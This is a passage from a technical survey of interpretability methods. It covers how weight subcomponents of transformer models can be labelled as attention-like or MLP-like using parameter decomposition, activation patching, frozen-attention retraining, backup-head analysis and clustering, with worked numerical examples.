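### The previous-token mechanism

L1H1 is the small model's previous-token head, but most of the other heads in layer 1 also attend to the previous token to some extent. To find the cause, the researchers began with the largest query and key subcomponents in the layer, q:316 and k:329. These are also the most often causally important, q:316 on 96.7 percent of tokens and k:329 on 99.8 percent. Both have their largest weights in L1H1 but also have substantial weights in other heads.

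Their static interaction strength is high at short offsets and weak or negative at long ones. The same pattern appears in several heads, as expected if a single pair produced recent-token attention across the layer.

The researchers then removed the query subcomponents one at a time and measured how the average attention changed. Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. This attention also collapsed when they removed only the pair's interaction, which is stronger evidence because q:316 interacts with other keys too. The static measure, which needs almost no text, had predicted the result.

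The pair is attention-like because it makes heads take information from another position. It is also a good candidate for one behaviour spread over several heads, which Anthropic's researchers suspected but hadn't confirmed in a real language model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that this is "attention head superposition", a term they reserve for layers that carry out more computations than the number of heads they spread them over.

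The query and key subcomponents don't show what information the heads bring forward, so the researchers compared the directions that each head's OV circuit reads and writes, giving more weight to directions in which the model's vectors vary. They left out L1H4, the only head that seemed uninvolved. The heads' read directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less, and their write directions overlapped about as much or slightly more. The heads therefore probably carry different information about the previous token, and one advantage of having several heads may be that together they can read more of this information than one could. The researchers call these differences from the random baseline very weak.

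This case also shows that the method can find a mechanism that runs on almost every token, even though its training favors subcomponents that are rarely used. Separating two such mechanisms in the same layer would probably be much harder, because the model would rarely use one without the other.

### One query subcomponent, several behaviours

The same query subcomponent, q:316, also interacts with k:119, a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the". k:119 is important on only 16 percent of tokens. The two interact most strongly at longer offsets and make heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, which could help the model close a bracket or continue a list.

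The pair's effects differ by head. L1H4 seems to attend to boundaries many tokens back, while L1H0 and L1H5 attend to ones only a few tokens back. In L1H1, the pair seems to make boundary tokens attend more to themselves. The same two subcomponents could contribute to attention-like behaviour in L1H4 and more local behaviour in L1H1. A label would therefore have to apply to a pair of subcomponents in a particular head, and perhaps on a particular kind of text.

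The verb subcomponent q:308 is more selective. It responds to "is" and similar words but is important mainly after "it" or "there". It interacts mostly with two key subcomponents, and mostly in L1H3: k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds most strongly to "there" and also to "here" and "it". The pairing of q:308 with k:218 isn't very precise, and a verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Both keys tend to be important together with the same four value subcomponents, but another value subcomponent, v:448, seems to go only with k:485.

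The gap between q:308's response and its importance suggests another score, which nobody seems to have tried. It would measure how much a subcomponent's importance varies with the other tokens across inputs on which it responds equally strongly. The score would be high for q:308, but also for some MLP subcomponents, because importance depends on the whole model, and a later layer may use or ignore a neuron's output depending on the rest of the text.

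### ASPD and its probes

VPD has been hard to apply to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) proposes a method called ASPD, which learns a set of features of the residual stream, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Each feature switches one weight subcomponent on or off, and the active subcomponents must reproduce the output of the matrix they came from. VPD instead uses the output of the whole model, which may be a poor training signal for one matrix deep inside a large network.

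The comparison used three weight matrices, one each from an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, an MLP layer in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention layer in Qwen-3-8B. A language model was given four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one text from a different subcomponent, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
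|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD, counting only importances above 0.1 | 53% | 22% | 26% |

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use VPD to label pieces of a large model. But Cao and colleagues trained the VPD versions themselves, and the method's inventors might have got better results.

ASPD's switches are weaker evidence of what a subcomponent does than VPD's causal importance. They show that a subcomponent helps to reproduce its own matrix's output, but the rest of the model may ignore that output. For query, key and value subcomponents, the switch also depends only on the vector at the same position. So a query subcomponent for verbs would be on whether the verb followed "it" or "she", unless earlier layers had already moved information about that word to the verb's position.

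#### Scoring induction and duplication

To find out what subcomponents do, Cao and colleagues compared their activity on two sets of tokens. Let $e_{t,c}$ be a subcomponent's response at token $t$, or zero if its switch is off. The probe score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P} |e_{t,c}| - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t \in N} |e_{t,c}|$$

where $P$ contains tokens on which the behaviour should occur and $N$ contains tokens on which it shouldn't. For induction, the text is a sequence of 60 random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and $P$ is the second copy. For duplication, the second half has the same tokens in a shuffled order. Both probes use four such texts, so each set contains 240 tokens.

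A high score indicates that the subcomponent's input depends on other positions, because a random token is special only if it has appeared before. But it doesn't show that the subcomponent or its head brought the information there. An MLP subcomponent in a later layer could get the same score by reading what an earlier induction head wrote. The probes also don't separate the two behaviours well, since every token in the second copy is a duplicate, whatever the order. Because $P$ always comes after $N$, a subcomponent that responded more strongly late in a text would also score well.

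Cao and colleagues ran the probes on a decomposition of all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 442,368 subcomponents. They needed to assign output subcomponents to heads, because the output matrix reads the results of all 12 heads side by side. They measured the share of a subcomponent's read direction that lies in each head's block:

$$\text{mass}_{h,c} = \frac{\lVert r_c^h\rVert^2}{\lVert r_c\rVert^2}$$

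The ranking for a particular head includes only subcomponents with a share of at least a quarter in that head. A subcomponent could therefore belong to as many as four heads, but one that read equally from all 12 would have a share of about 0.08 in each and belong to none. The rule locates subcomponents more precisely but gives no evidence about their function. It also ignores how large each head's results are, so a subcomponent could belong to a head that rarely sends it anything.

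With this rule, output subcomponent 228 of head H5.5, a known induction head, ranked among the top five on the induction probe. Output subcomponent 224 of H3.0, a known duplicate-token head, ranked first for duplicate tokens and second for duplicate names. Training didn't use these known roles, so the matches are good evidence that ASPD finds real structure in the model.

#### From pairs of subcomponents to a score

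The same decomposition gives a second explanation of previous-token attention. In a prompt that begins "When Mary and John went to the store", GPT-2's head H4.11 attends from "went" to "John". Part of this attention comes from query and key subcomponents that are active on many tokens, up to 23 percent. Another part comes from query subcomponents for words that follow a name, paired with a key subcomponent for names. Removing these changed the attention from "went" to "John" the most. So a previous-token head in GPT-2 may combine a general mechanism with more specific ones. Cao and colleagues didn't report whether the general part spans several heads, as it does in the VPD model.

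They also measure how much a value subcomponent $c$ at position $j$ contributes to an output subcomponent $c'$ at position $i$:

$$C_{ij} = A^h_{ij}\; e_{j,c}\,\big(u_c^h \cdot r_{c'}^h\big)\, g_{i,c'}$$

The last factor is the output subcomponent's switch. Although they use this to trace circuits, it could also provide a label. For an illustration, one could take the contribution from the position itself and divide it by the total size of the contributions from all positions:

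$$\frac{|C_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \le i} |C_{ij}|} = \frac{A^h_{ii}\,|e_{i,c}|}{\sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,|e_{j,c}|}$$

The last two factors are the same for every $j$, so they cancel. In "red car", suppose a value subcomponent has a response of 2 at "red" and 1 at "car", and the head attends from "car" with weights of 0.7 to "red" and 0.3 to "car". The own-position share is $0.3 / (1.4 + 0.3) \approx 0.18$, so the subcomponent is mostly attention-like in this head and on this text.

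This score is the value-weighted share from whole heads, applied to one subcomponent. It has the same weakness for a constant first token, and the same correction should work. If a subcomponent spans several heads, we have to add their contributions before taking sizes, and then the factors no longer cancel. The share also can't label query or key subcomponents, because they affect the attention weights themselves. Labeling those would require changing the subcomponent and seeing how the attention weights change.

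### Splitting by singular vectors

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split matrices without any such training, using singular value decomposition. This standard procedure writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces whose read directions are mutually perpendicular, as are their write directions. They applied it separately to each head's QK and OV circuits and to the two matrices of each MLP layer.

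A piece of a QK circuit here already involves two positions, which is simpler than having to match separate query and key pieces. A piece with strength $\sigma$ and directions $a$ and $b$ adds $\sigma\,(a \cdot x_i)(b \cdot x_j)$ to the attention score, up to scaling. The researchers then learn a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each piece, trying to set as many as possible to zero while preserving the model's predictions on one task. For OV and MLP pieces, lowering the multiplier replaces the normal input with one from a slightly different prompt that has a different answer. They don't do this for QK pieces because a head has only one softmax, and mixing two sets of scores in it could produce misleading attention.

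On three standard tasks, including the one with the repeated name, they found that a small number of directions accounted for most of the computation. Heads that earlier researchers had assigned a single role, such as copying a name to the end of a prompt, performed several overlapping functions.

Ahmad and colleagues' pieces are less suitable for labelling than VPD's. Each piece belongs to a single head by construction, so the method can't find one pair that produces previous-token attention across a layer. It also can't find more pieces than the rank of the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues describe VPD as similar to singular value decomposition, except that it allows more pieces and accounts for the nonlinear functions that follow. Most importantly, the multipliers that Ahmad and colleagues learn show whether a piece matters for a task, not whether it moves information between positions.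 For example, an OV piece may have a multiplier of 1 in a head that attends to its own position.

### Reading weights through their effect on words

The newest method, DV-Lens, starts from the model's predictions. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, take each column of a weight matrix and estimate which output words become more or less likely when the model uses slightly more of it. For a column $w$, the result is

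$$\bar{r} = W_U\,\bar{J}\,w$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the average effect of a small change in the matrix's output on the model's final vector, and $W_U$ turns that vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. An older approach multiplies $w$ by $W_U$ directly, which ignores everything the later layers do.

DV-Lens applies to query, key, value, output and MLP matrices, so it may be useful for comparing attention and MLP weights. When Cui and colleagues made small changes to matrix columns in nine models, DV-Lens correctly predicted whether a word's score would rise or fall 98 percent of the time. Editing the weights also moved the probabilities of chosen words in the predicted direction in 21 models.

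But DV-Lens can't supply the label, because it combines the effects on all the predicted positions in a text before averaging over texts. If one column made "London" more likely at its own position and another made it more likely five tokens later, both would have the same list of words after the averaging. The list shows the content of a column's effect but not where the information came from.

Keeping the positions separate would help only a little, because the effect $\bar{J}$ passes through all the later layers, where heads can copy an MLP layer's result to other positions. An ordinary neuron would then seem to move information between positions, although it had used only the vector at its own position.

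## Testing a label by patching and retraining

Scores computed from attention patterns, replacement models or weights estimate whether a subcomponent uses information from other positions. An experimenter can also test this directly by changing the input or the model and measuring the change in the subcomponent's effect.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two inputs. The experimenter runs the model on a source input and saves the output of one piece, such as a head or an MLP layer. They then run the model on a target input, replace the piece's output with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there. If $m$ measures the behaviour of interest, such as how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, the result is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

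$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}}$$

A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means the model behaves as it did on the source input.

If a piece has the same output on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it. This is useful for labelling, because one can choose inputs that differ only at other positions or only in the current token.

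*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from a successful run into a failed one tests whether the piece's output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can also depend on the metric and on how one changes the input, so a label should ideally hold across more than one metric and more than one way of changing the input.

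### How models assemble words

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to separate the work of attention from that of MLP layers. Meta's Llama 2 7B has a single token for "poor", but it can also receive the word as two tokens, "po" and "or", which it then has to combine. To measure how well it did this, Busigin and Pinter took the vector at the last token of the split word, in the second-to-last layer, and computed its cosine similarity to the vector the model produces for the single token.

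Some splits work much better than others, so they paired a successful split with a failed one that shared a token:

- Pairs with the same last token, such as "po|or" (0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). The vector at the last position starts out identical, so any difference has to come from the first token.
- Pairs with the same first token, such as "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Here attention has almost the same information to bring forward, and the difference comes from the token at the last position itself.

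In the 6,409 pairs with the same last token, patching the attention output of layer 1 (counting from 0) at the last position closed 53 percent of the gap. In the 6,254 pairs with the same first token, the same patch closed 1 percent, while patching the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53 percent.

Together, the two results support a two-stage account, in which attention brings information about the first token to the last position and the MLP layer combines it with the token already there. Neither result is enough alone. In the pairs with the same last token, MLP patches closed up to 28 percent of the gap, even though an MLP layer moves nothing between positions, because attention had already changed the input to those layers. The 1 percent shows only that attention's output was nearly the same in both runs, not that attention had no effect.

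The second token affects the query, so it could have changed where the heads attended and made the outputs differ. But Busigin and Pinter measured the attention outputs and found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 within a pair, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens. So the layer's attention output depends mostly on the other position, which makes it attention-like for this task.

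Three heads account for most of the effect. Patching head 27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 percent, and all three closed 39 percent. Nearly all of this went through the values at the first position, and patching queries, keys or attention patterns did almost nothing. The query and key subcomponents may still matter, because patching can't reveal a contribution that doesn't vary between runs. The last token is the same in both runs, so the queries probably are too.

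Two controls make the result more convincing. In the first, patching in the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8 percent of the gap. The second used ordinary phrases with the same last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", and a slightly different metric that worked for both these phrases and split words. On that metric, the attention patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap for the phrases and 50.8 percent for split words. The same layer can therefore be strongly attention-like on one kind of text and much less so on another.

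Busigin and Pinter found the two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Models that encode relative positions by rotating queries and keys needed 1 to 5 layers to assemble a word, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10. The test words all have a token of their own, and the researchers artificially split them into several. Rare words and names that always take several tokens may work differently.

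### Retraining with frozen attention

Another approach is to take away an ability before training and see which tasks the model can still learn. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared a standard transformer with three variants:

- Frozen-MLP keeps the MLP weights at their random starting values.
- Frozen-QK does the same with the query and key weights.
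- MixiT replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random matrix, so where a position gets its information never depends on the text.

In the table, retrieval means finding the value that goes with a key in a list of up to 30 random pairs. The multi-step induction task requires looking up what followed a token's last occurrence, then repeating the lookup with the result. Higher scores are better except for log perplexity, which measures the error in predicting the next token.

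| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Multi-step induction | 99.99% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Wikipedia text, log perplexity | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | – | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | – | 90.9% | 92.6% |
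| Memorising random pairs, bits per trained parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

MixiT, which has no learned attention, can still do addition, bracket checking and sentiment classification, but not retrieval or induction. It is also much worse than the standard model at predicting text. On Wikipedia, the standard model's probability for the correct next token was about 2.6 times as high as MixiT's, by geometric mean.

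Memorisation depends most on the MLP layers, although the standard model stores more per parameter than any of the variants. (A sentence in the paper swaps the figures for Frozen-MLP and Frozen-QK, but the reported accuracies fit the order shown here.)

Frozen-QK does so well because its attention still depends on the text. Its query and key matrices are random, but the vectors they multiply come from trained weights, so the model can learn vectors that make the random matrices match the right positions. In one trained model, a first-layer head attended to the previous token, and a second-layer head then found the answer. These heads performed induction only after training, but a score based only on query and key weights would be the same before and after, because training didn't change those weights.

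MixiT's attention is still attention-like under the definition used here, since it takes information from other positions, but the text doesn't affect which positions it draws from. Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT's performance to test whether a task requires reasoning from the context. But a retrained model may find a different solution from the original, so MixiT's success at addition doesn't show that a standard transformer adds without text-dependent attention. Retraining is better evidence about what a task requires than about what a particular subcomponent does.

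### Swapping the other positions

To label a piece in an existing model, one can hold the current token fixed, change the tokens at other positions, and see whether the piece's effect changes. Then one does the reverse. Let $e_c(t, C)$ be the effect of piece $c$ when the current token is $t$ and the other tokens are $C$. For an attention subcomponent, this could be the difference between the head's output with and without it. The two changes are

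$$\Delta_{\text{context}} = \lVert e_c(t, C') - e_c(t, C)\rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{token}} = \lVert e_c(t', C) - e_c(t, C)\rVert$$

and a simple score, offered here as an illustration, is $\Delta_{\text{context}} / (\Delta_{\text{context}} + \Delta_{\text{token}})$.

The value subcomponent in the "red car" example has responses of 2 at "red" and 1 at "car", with attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so its effect is $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.7$. If its response is 0 at "blue" and 3 at "bus", and the weights stay the same, the effect is 0.3 for "blue car", a change of 1.4, and 2.3 for "red bus", a change of 0.6. The score is $1.4 / (1.4 + 0.6) = 0.7$, so this subcomponent is mostly attention-like.

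The swap has two advantages over measuring the size of contributions. For a head that attends only to a marker at the start of every text, $\Delta_{\text{context}}$ is 0 as long as the swap leaves the marker in place, so the test doesn't count the head as bringing in information. Contribution scores also miss the effect of an inactive token, but the test detects it because replacing that token with an active one changes the output.

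Nobody seems to have published this exact score, but researchers have used both halves of the design for other purposes. In an early example, *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) studied LSTMs, an older kind of language model. It kept a stretch of text the same, shuffled the words before it, and measured how strongly each unit depended on those earlier words. It based this method on experiments measuring how people's brain responses to films and stories depend on earlier scenes.

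*Neuron to Graph* (2023) kept the token on which a neuron fired and removed the earlier tokens step by step. Activation often fell in jumps. One neuron in layer 4 needed both "category: reptiles" and the ending "idae", as in "Gekkonidae". Neurons in later layers generally needed more context.

Swapping tokens tests only whether a component depends on those tokens. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, found that the MLP layers at the last position raised the scores of many attributes that fitted the question, in much the same way whatever the subject. The researchers concluded that these outputs don't depend on the subject, but suspected that they do depend on the other words in the question.

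The reverse test keeps the surrounding text and changes the token. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoder features that seemed to detect reasoning by inserting a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text without any reasoning. They measured the change in activation with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. They called a feature "token-driven" if $d$ was at least 0.8, and "context-dependent" if $d$ was below 0.2 or the change wasn't statistically significant. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 percent of the features activated.

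These thresholds could also be used for labelling if each insertion were a single token. Some of the original insertions were phrases of two or three tokens, and each feature's category came from the kind of insertion with the strongest effect. A "token-driven" feature may therefore need information from a neighbouring token, which would require attention.

Many features would probably look local on this test. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76 percent of the features in an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 could each be activated by a single token. But a feature that responds to a token alone may still respond more or less strongly depending on the context, so the test needs both halves.

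### The problem of earlier mixing

The main weakness of the swap is that an MLP-like piece can fail it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron in layer 6 of a Pythia model that activates on the word "return" only in Go code. The neuron's only input is the vector at "return", but earlier heads must have added to that vector the information that the text was Go code. Changing the surrounding code would therefore change the neuron's activation, and the swap would make it look attention-like.

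This can happen as early as the first layer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studies six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on what the tokens are. Their combined output roughly summarizes the surrounding text and feeds into the MLP neurons in the same layer. One of these neurons separates Commonwealth from American English. Words like "favour" and "NHS" raise its input, while "favor" and "Texas" lower it.

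To check his account, Gibson put "the" at the current position, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured what the six heads contributed to each neuron's input. His approximation, calculated mostly from the weights, had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution across 1,000 texts. Even with the current token fixed, the neurons' inputs varied with the rest of the text, so the neurons would count as attention-like under a simple swap.

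The same test would give the opposite answer in Pythia models. Their MLP layers and heads run in parallel, so the first MLP layer reads a vector that no head has changed and that depends only on the current token. The test would correctly label all of that layer's neurons MLP-like. The neurons do the same kind of work in both models, and only the order of the layers differs.

The solution is to hold constant both the token and the piece's input at its position. The experimenter runs the model on the original text and saves $x_i$, the vector entering the piece's layer at position $i$. They then run the model on the changed text, but replace the vector entering that layer at position $i$ with the saved one and leave the other positions as they are. Any remaining change in the effect must come through the layer's own heads.

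This borrows from path patching, which changes a component's influence along one route and leaves its other routes alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) patches one head while freezing all the others, records what a chosen receiver would compute, and then patches only that receiver in a final run. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses the method on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17", where it can alter what MLP layer 10 contributes directly to the prediction without altering what layer 11 receives. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) formalizes the method by giving every path through the network its own copy of the input, so one can change a single copy.

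With $x_i$ fixed, the outputs of MLP and query subcomponents can't change, because both read only $x_i$. The test therefore gives no new information about an MLP subcomponent. A query subcomponent's effect can still change, because that effect depends on the keys at other positions. To test the verb subcomponent q:308, one would fix the vector at "is" and measure how much removing q:308 changes the head's output, first with "there" in the context and then with "she" in its place. The known pattern of q:308's causal importance suggests a large difference between the two.

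The head may respond in unusual ways to the combined input, because one text's vector at position $i$ never occurs naturally with another text's vectors everywhere else. Swapping in similar words should reduce this risk. Because of softmax, even the output of a head that reads only its own position may change a little when the other positions do. To measure how much of the change comes from the value vectors alone, one can freeze the original attention weights and repeat the test.

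Alternatively, one can leave the input alone and block attention between chosen positions, which is called attention knockout. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks one kind of connection at a time, in every head across four consecutive layers, and compares the result with blocking other kinds in the same layers, because a knockout changes the model's computation and could do damage for unrelated reasons. To label a piece, one would block attention from its position to all other positions in its own layer only, since blocking earlier layers would bring back the problem of earlier mixing.

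### Backup behaviour

Later components can hide a piece's effect. The circuit for prompts about Alice and Bob in GPT-2 small contains backup heads, which contribute more when the main name-copying heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), one backup head raised the correct name's score relative to the wrong name's by only 0.07 in the intact model, but by 0.21 after the researchers removed the main heads. A test based on the head's effect in the intact model would have measured very little, even though the head already attended to the correct name with a weight of 0.29.

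Ablation is unreliable for the same reason, as the "Aunt Sally" experiment suggested. A swap that changes a head's output may barely affect the model's prediction.

Most descriptions of backup suggest that something switches on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is there all along. They asked four chat models whether statements were true and found one or two MLP neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength $\lambda$ of this signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later piece $r$ supported the right answer. The contribution was close to a straight line:

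$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

For example, if $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$, the piece contributes −1.0 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is removed. Its usual opposition has disappeared, which can look like the piece stepping in. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a piece that switches on, because it gives only two points and both explanations fit them.

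Of the 81 later pieces tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two other strengths fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law.

This may not explain every case. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, while the heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so, which looks like the release of an existing opposition. But cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the selected backup heads didn't reproduce the backup heads' response to full removal, so at least some of the compensation must depend on indirect routes.

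MLP layers can also compensate for changes to attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work in which late-layer MLP neurons counteracted a head, and this effect weakened when the head was removed. So if a swap changes a head's output, a later MLP neuron may cancel part of the change before it reaches the prediction, making the head look less attention-like than it is.

For labelling, it is safer to measure a subcomponent's effect on its own head's output, or to freeze later components while testing it. These tests give up some information, because a subcomponent can change its head's output without the rest of the model using the change. Checking its causal importance, or removing it together with its likely backups, can help rule that out.

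## What a label says about a cluster

A single attention head needs at least four subcomponents to move information, so a label for one subcomponent describes only a fragment of a mechanism. A cluster that contained all the pieces of one computation would be the natural thing to label. Researchers have published several ways to form clusters, and a few counts of the attention and MLP parts in larger circuits, but nobody seems to have published a score that rates clusters as attention-like or MLP-like.

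### Clusters as a short description

Bushnaq and colleagues form clusters by looking for the grouping that gives the shortest record of which parts the model needed at each position. They count a cluster as important at a position if any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01 there. With $k$ clusters, the cost of a grouping is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m=1}^{k} s_m\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_m\right)$$

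where $s_m$ is the number of positions at which cluster $m$ is important and $r_m$ is the number of subcomponents in it. Naming one cluster out of $k$ takes $\log_2 k$ bits. The other term charges for size, because anyone who wants to know what the model did at a position has to look at every subcomponent in the clusters it used there. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much size matters.

Suppose there are 1,024 clusters and $\alpha = 1$. Two subcomponents that are each important at 100 positions cost $2 \times 100 \times (10 + 1) = 2{,}200$ as separate clusters. If they are both important at 80 of those positions, a merged cluster is important at 120 positions and costs about $120 \times (10 + 2) = 1{,}440$, so merging pays. If they never coincide, the merged cluster costs about 2,400 and it is better to keep them apart. (Each merge also shortens the names of all the other clusters very slightly,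 which these figures ignore.)

The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Always choosing the merge that gives the lowest value of the objective it minimizes could leave it stuck with a poor grouping, so it picks at random but favours merges that give low values. It picks one of the five best merges about 63 percent of the time. It continues until only one cluster is left, then returns to the step at which merging stopped lowering the objective.

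The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. For two subcomponents that are important equally often, merging lowers the cost if

$$\alpha < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $p$ is the probability that one is important given that the other is. With 10,000 clusters and $\alpha = 1$, the method merges pairs that coincide more than 13 percent of the time. With $\alpha = 10$, they have to coincide more than 60 percent of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully, because they rarely needed clusters to interpret the model. A cluster could therefore gain or lose its attention pieces, and with them its label, because of a fairly arbitrary setting.

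A more serious problem for labelling is that the algorithm only counts how often subcomponents are important at the same position. In "there is", the key subcomponent that responds to "there" is important at "there", and the query subcomponent that responds to "is" is important at "is". They are almost never important at the same position, so the algorithm's criterion doesn't favour merging them. But q:316 and k:329, the pair behind the previous-token behaviour, are important together on at least 96.5 percent of tokens, because each is important almost everywhere. The algorithm would merge them at any reasonable $\alpha$, and would probably add any other subcomponent that is nearly always important. So it can put both halves of an attention mechanism in one cluster for a reason unrelated to attention, and split some of the clearest examples of moved information across two clusters.

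One could fix this by counting coincidences between positions that attention connects. As an illustration, the link between subcomponent $c$ at the receiving position and $c'$ at the supplying position, through head $h$, could be

$$s^h_{cc'} = \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; g_{i,c}\; g_{j,c'}$$

If the head attends from "is" to "there" with a weight of 0.6 and both subcomponents have an importance of 1, this pair of positions adds 0.6 to the link and nothing to the same-position count. The terms with $j < i$ link different positions, so their share of the total would also be a rough score for the cluster. Subcomponents that are always important would have strong links to everything, so one would first have to subtract the links expected by chance.

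### Clusters from correlated importance

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2026) describes a second clustering method. It computes the Pearson correlation between the importance scores of each pair of subcomponents across many inputs. The correlation is 1 if the two scores rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. The method then builds a graph whose nodes are the subcomponents, with stronger links between those whose scores are more alike. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from this graph to place strongly linked nodes close together, then divides the nodes into groups.

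Correlation treats subcomponents that are almost always important differently from VPD's cost. If q:316 and k:329 are each unimportant on only a few tokens, and those tokens are unrelated, their correlation is about zero even though both are important almost everywhere. That seems better for separating general machinery from specific mechanisms, though it could miss a general mechanism whose parts do belong together. Correlating scores position by position would share the other weakness of VPD's algorithm, because the scores of the key for "there" and the query for "is" would still not vary together.

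On synthetic models with known circuits, the method recovered the true structure, including links between layers. On small language models, it found clusters that span several layers. The texts that activated these clusters most suggested consistent functions, such as tracking important entities or handling verb tense. The paper presents the clusters as hypotheses for later causal tests.

A description of a cluster's function, such as "verb tense", also doesn't determine whether the cluster is attention-like or MLP-like. The same example texts could fit a cluster that reads the tense from the ending of the current verb, which is MLP-like, or one that reads it from an earlier verb in the sentence, which is attention-like.

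### Ten similarity measures compared

Both methods assume that subcomponents with the same job are important at the same time. Mayner tested this assumption in 2026 at Goodfire, the company behind VPD, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. Mayner kept the decompositions fixed and changed only the similarity measure used to group subcomponents.

Before running the test, Mayner had expected Fisher cosine to do better than coactivation and had planned to use it as the main method. Fisher cosine compares subcomponents by how they affect the model's output, while coactivation compares them only by when they are causally important.

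The main test used 20 decompositions of small networks, 15 made with SPD and 5 with VPD. The networks' weights determine the correct grouping for each decomposition. Mayner scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of items belong together, corrected for chance. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0.

| Similarity measure | Mean adjusted Rand index |
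|---|---|
| Coactivation, using the full importance values | 0.992 |
| Coactivation, counting importances above 0.1 | 0.976 |
| Coactivation, counting importances above 0.01 | 0.761 |
| Full K-FAC (uses gradients and the weights) | 0.248 |
| Tangent-field (also uses gradients) | 0.211 |
| Conditional Fisher | 0.096 |
| Random shuffle | −0.001 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 |
| Hellinger | −0.014 |
| Identity-G (a control that ignores direction) | −0.021 |

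Coactivation recovered the groups almost perfectly, while Fisher cosine did no better than chance. The third row matters for VPD, whose clustering algorithm uses a threshold of 0.01 by default. The drop from 0.992 to 0.761 is uncertain, with an interval from a loss of 0.68 to no loss, but using the full values looks safer.

These networks are residual MLPs, which have no attention and no token positions, so every correct cluster in the test is MLP-like. The test therefore can't show whether coactivation would recover an attention-like cluster. The test also favours coactivation, because subcomponents that process the same input feature should be important whenever that feature is present, so timing alone can identify the group. In the toy induction model that Christensen and Smith decomposed, the query subcomponent of each layer was important at one position and the key subcomponent at another.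 A measure of coactivation at a single position would probably do badly there.

Mayner also built 27 decompositions in which coactivation carried no information about the correct groups. On these, Fisher cosine scored 0.36 and full K-FAC 0.31, while coactivation stayed at chance. Mayner treats this as a check on the instruments, not as evidence that Fisher cosine works whenever coactivation fails. Still, it shows that evidence other than timing can identify a group, which could be useful for mechanisms spread over several positions.

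#### Results on the language model

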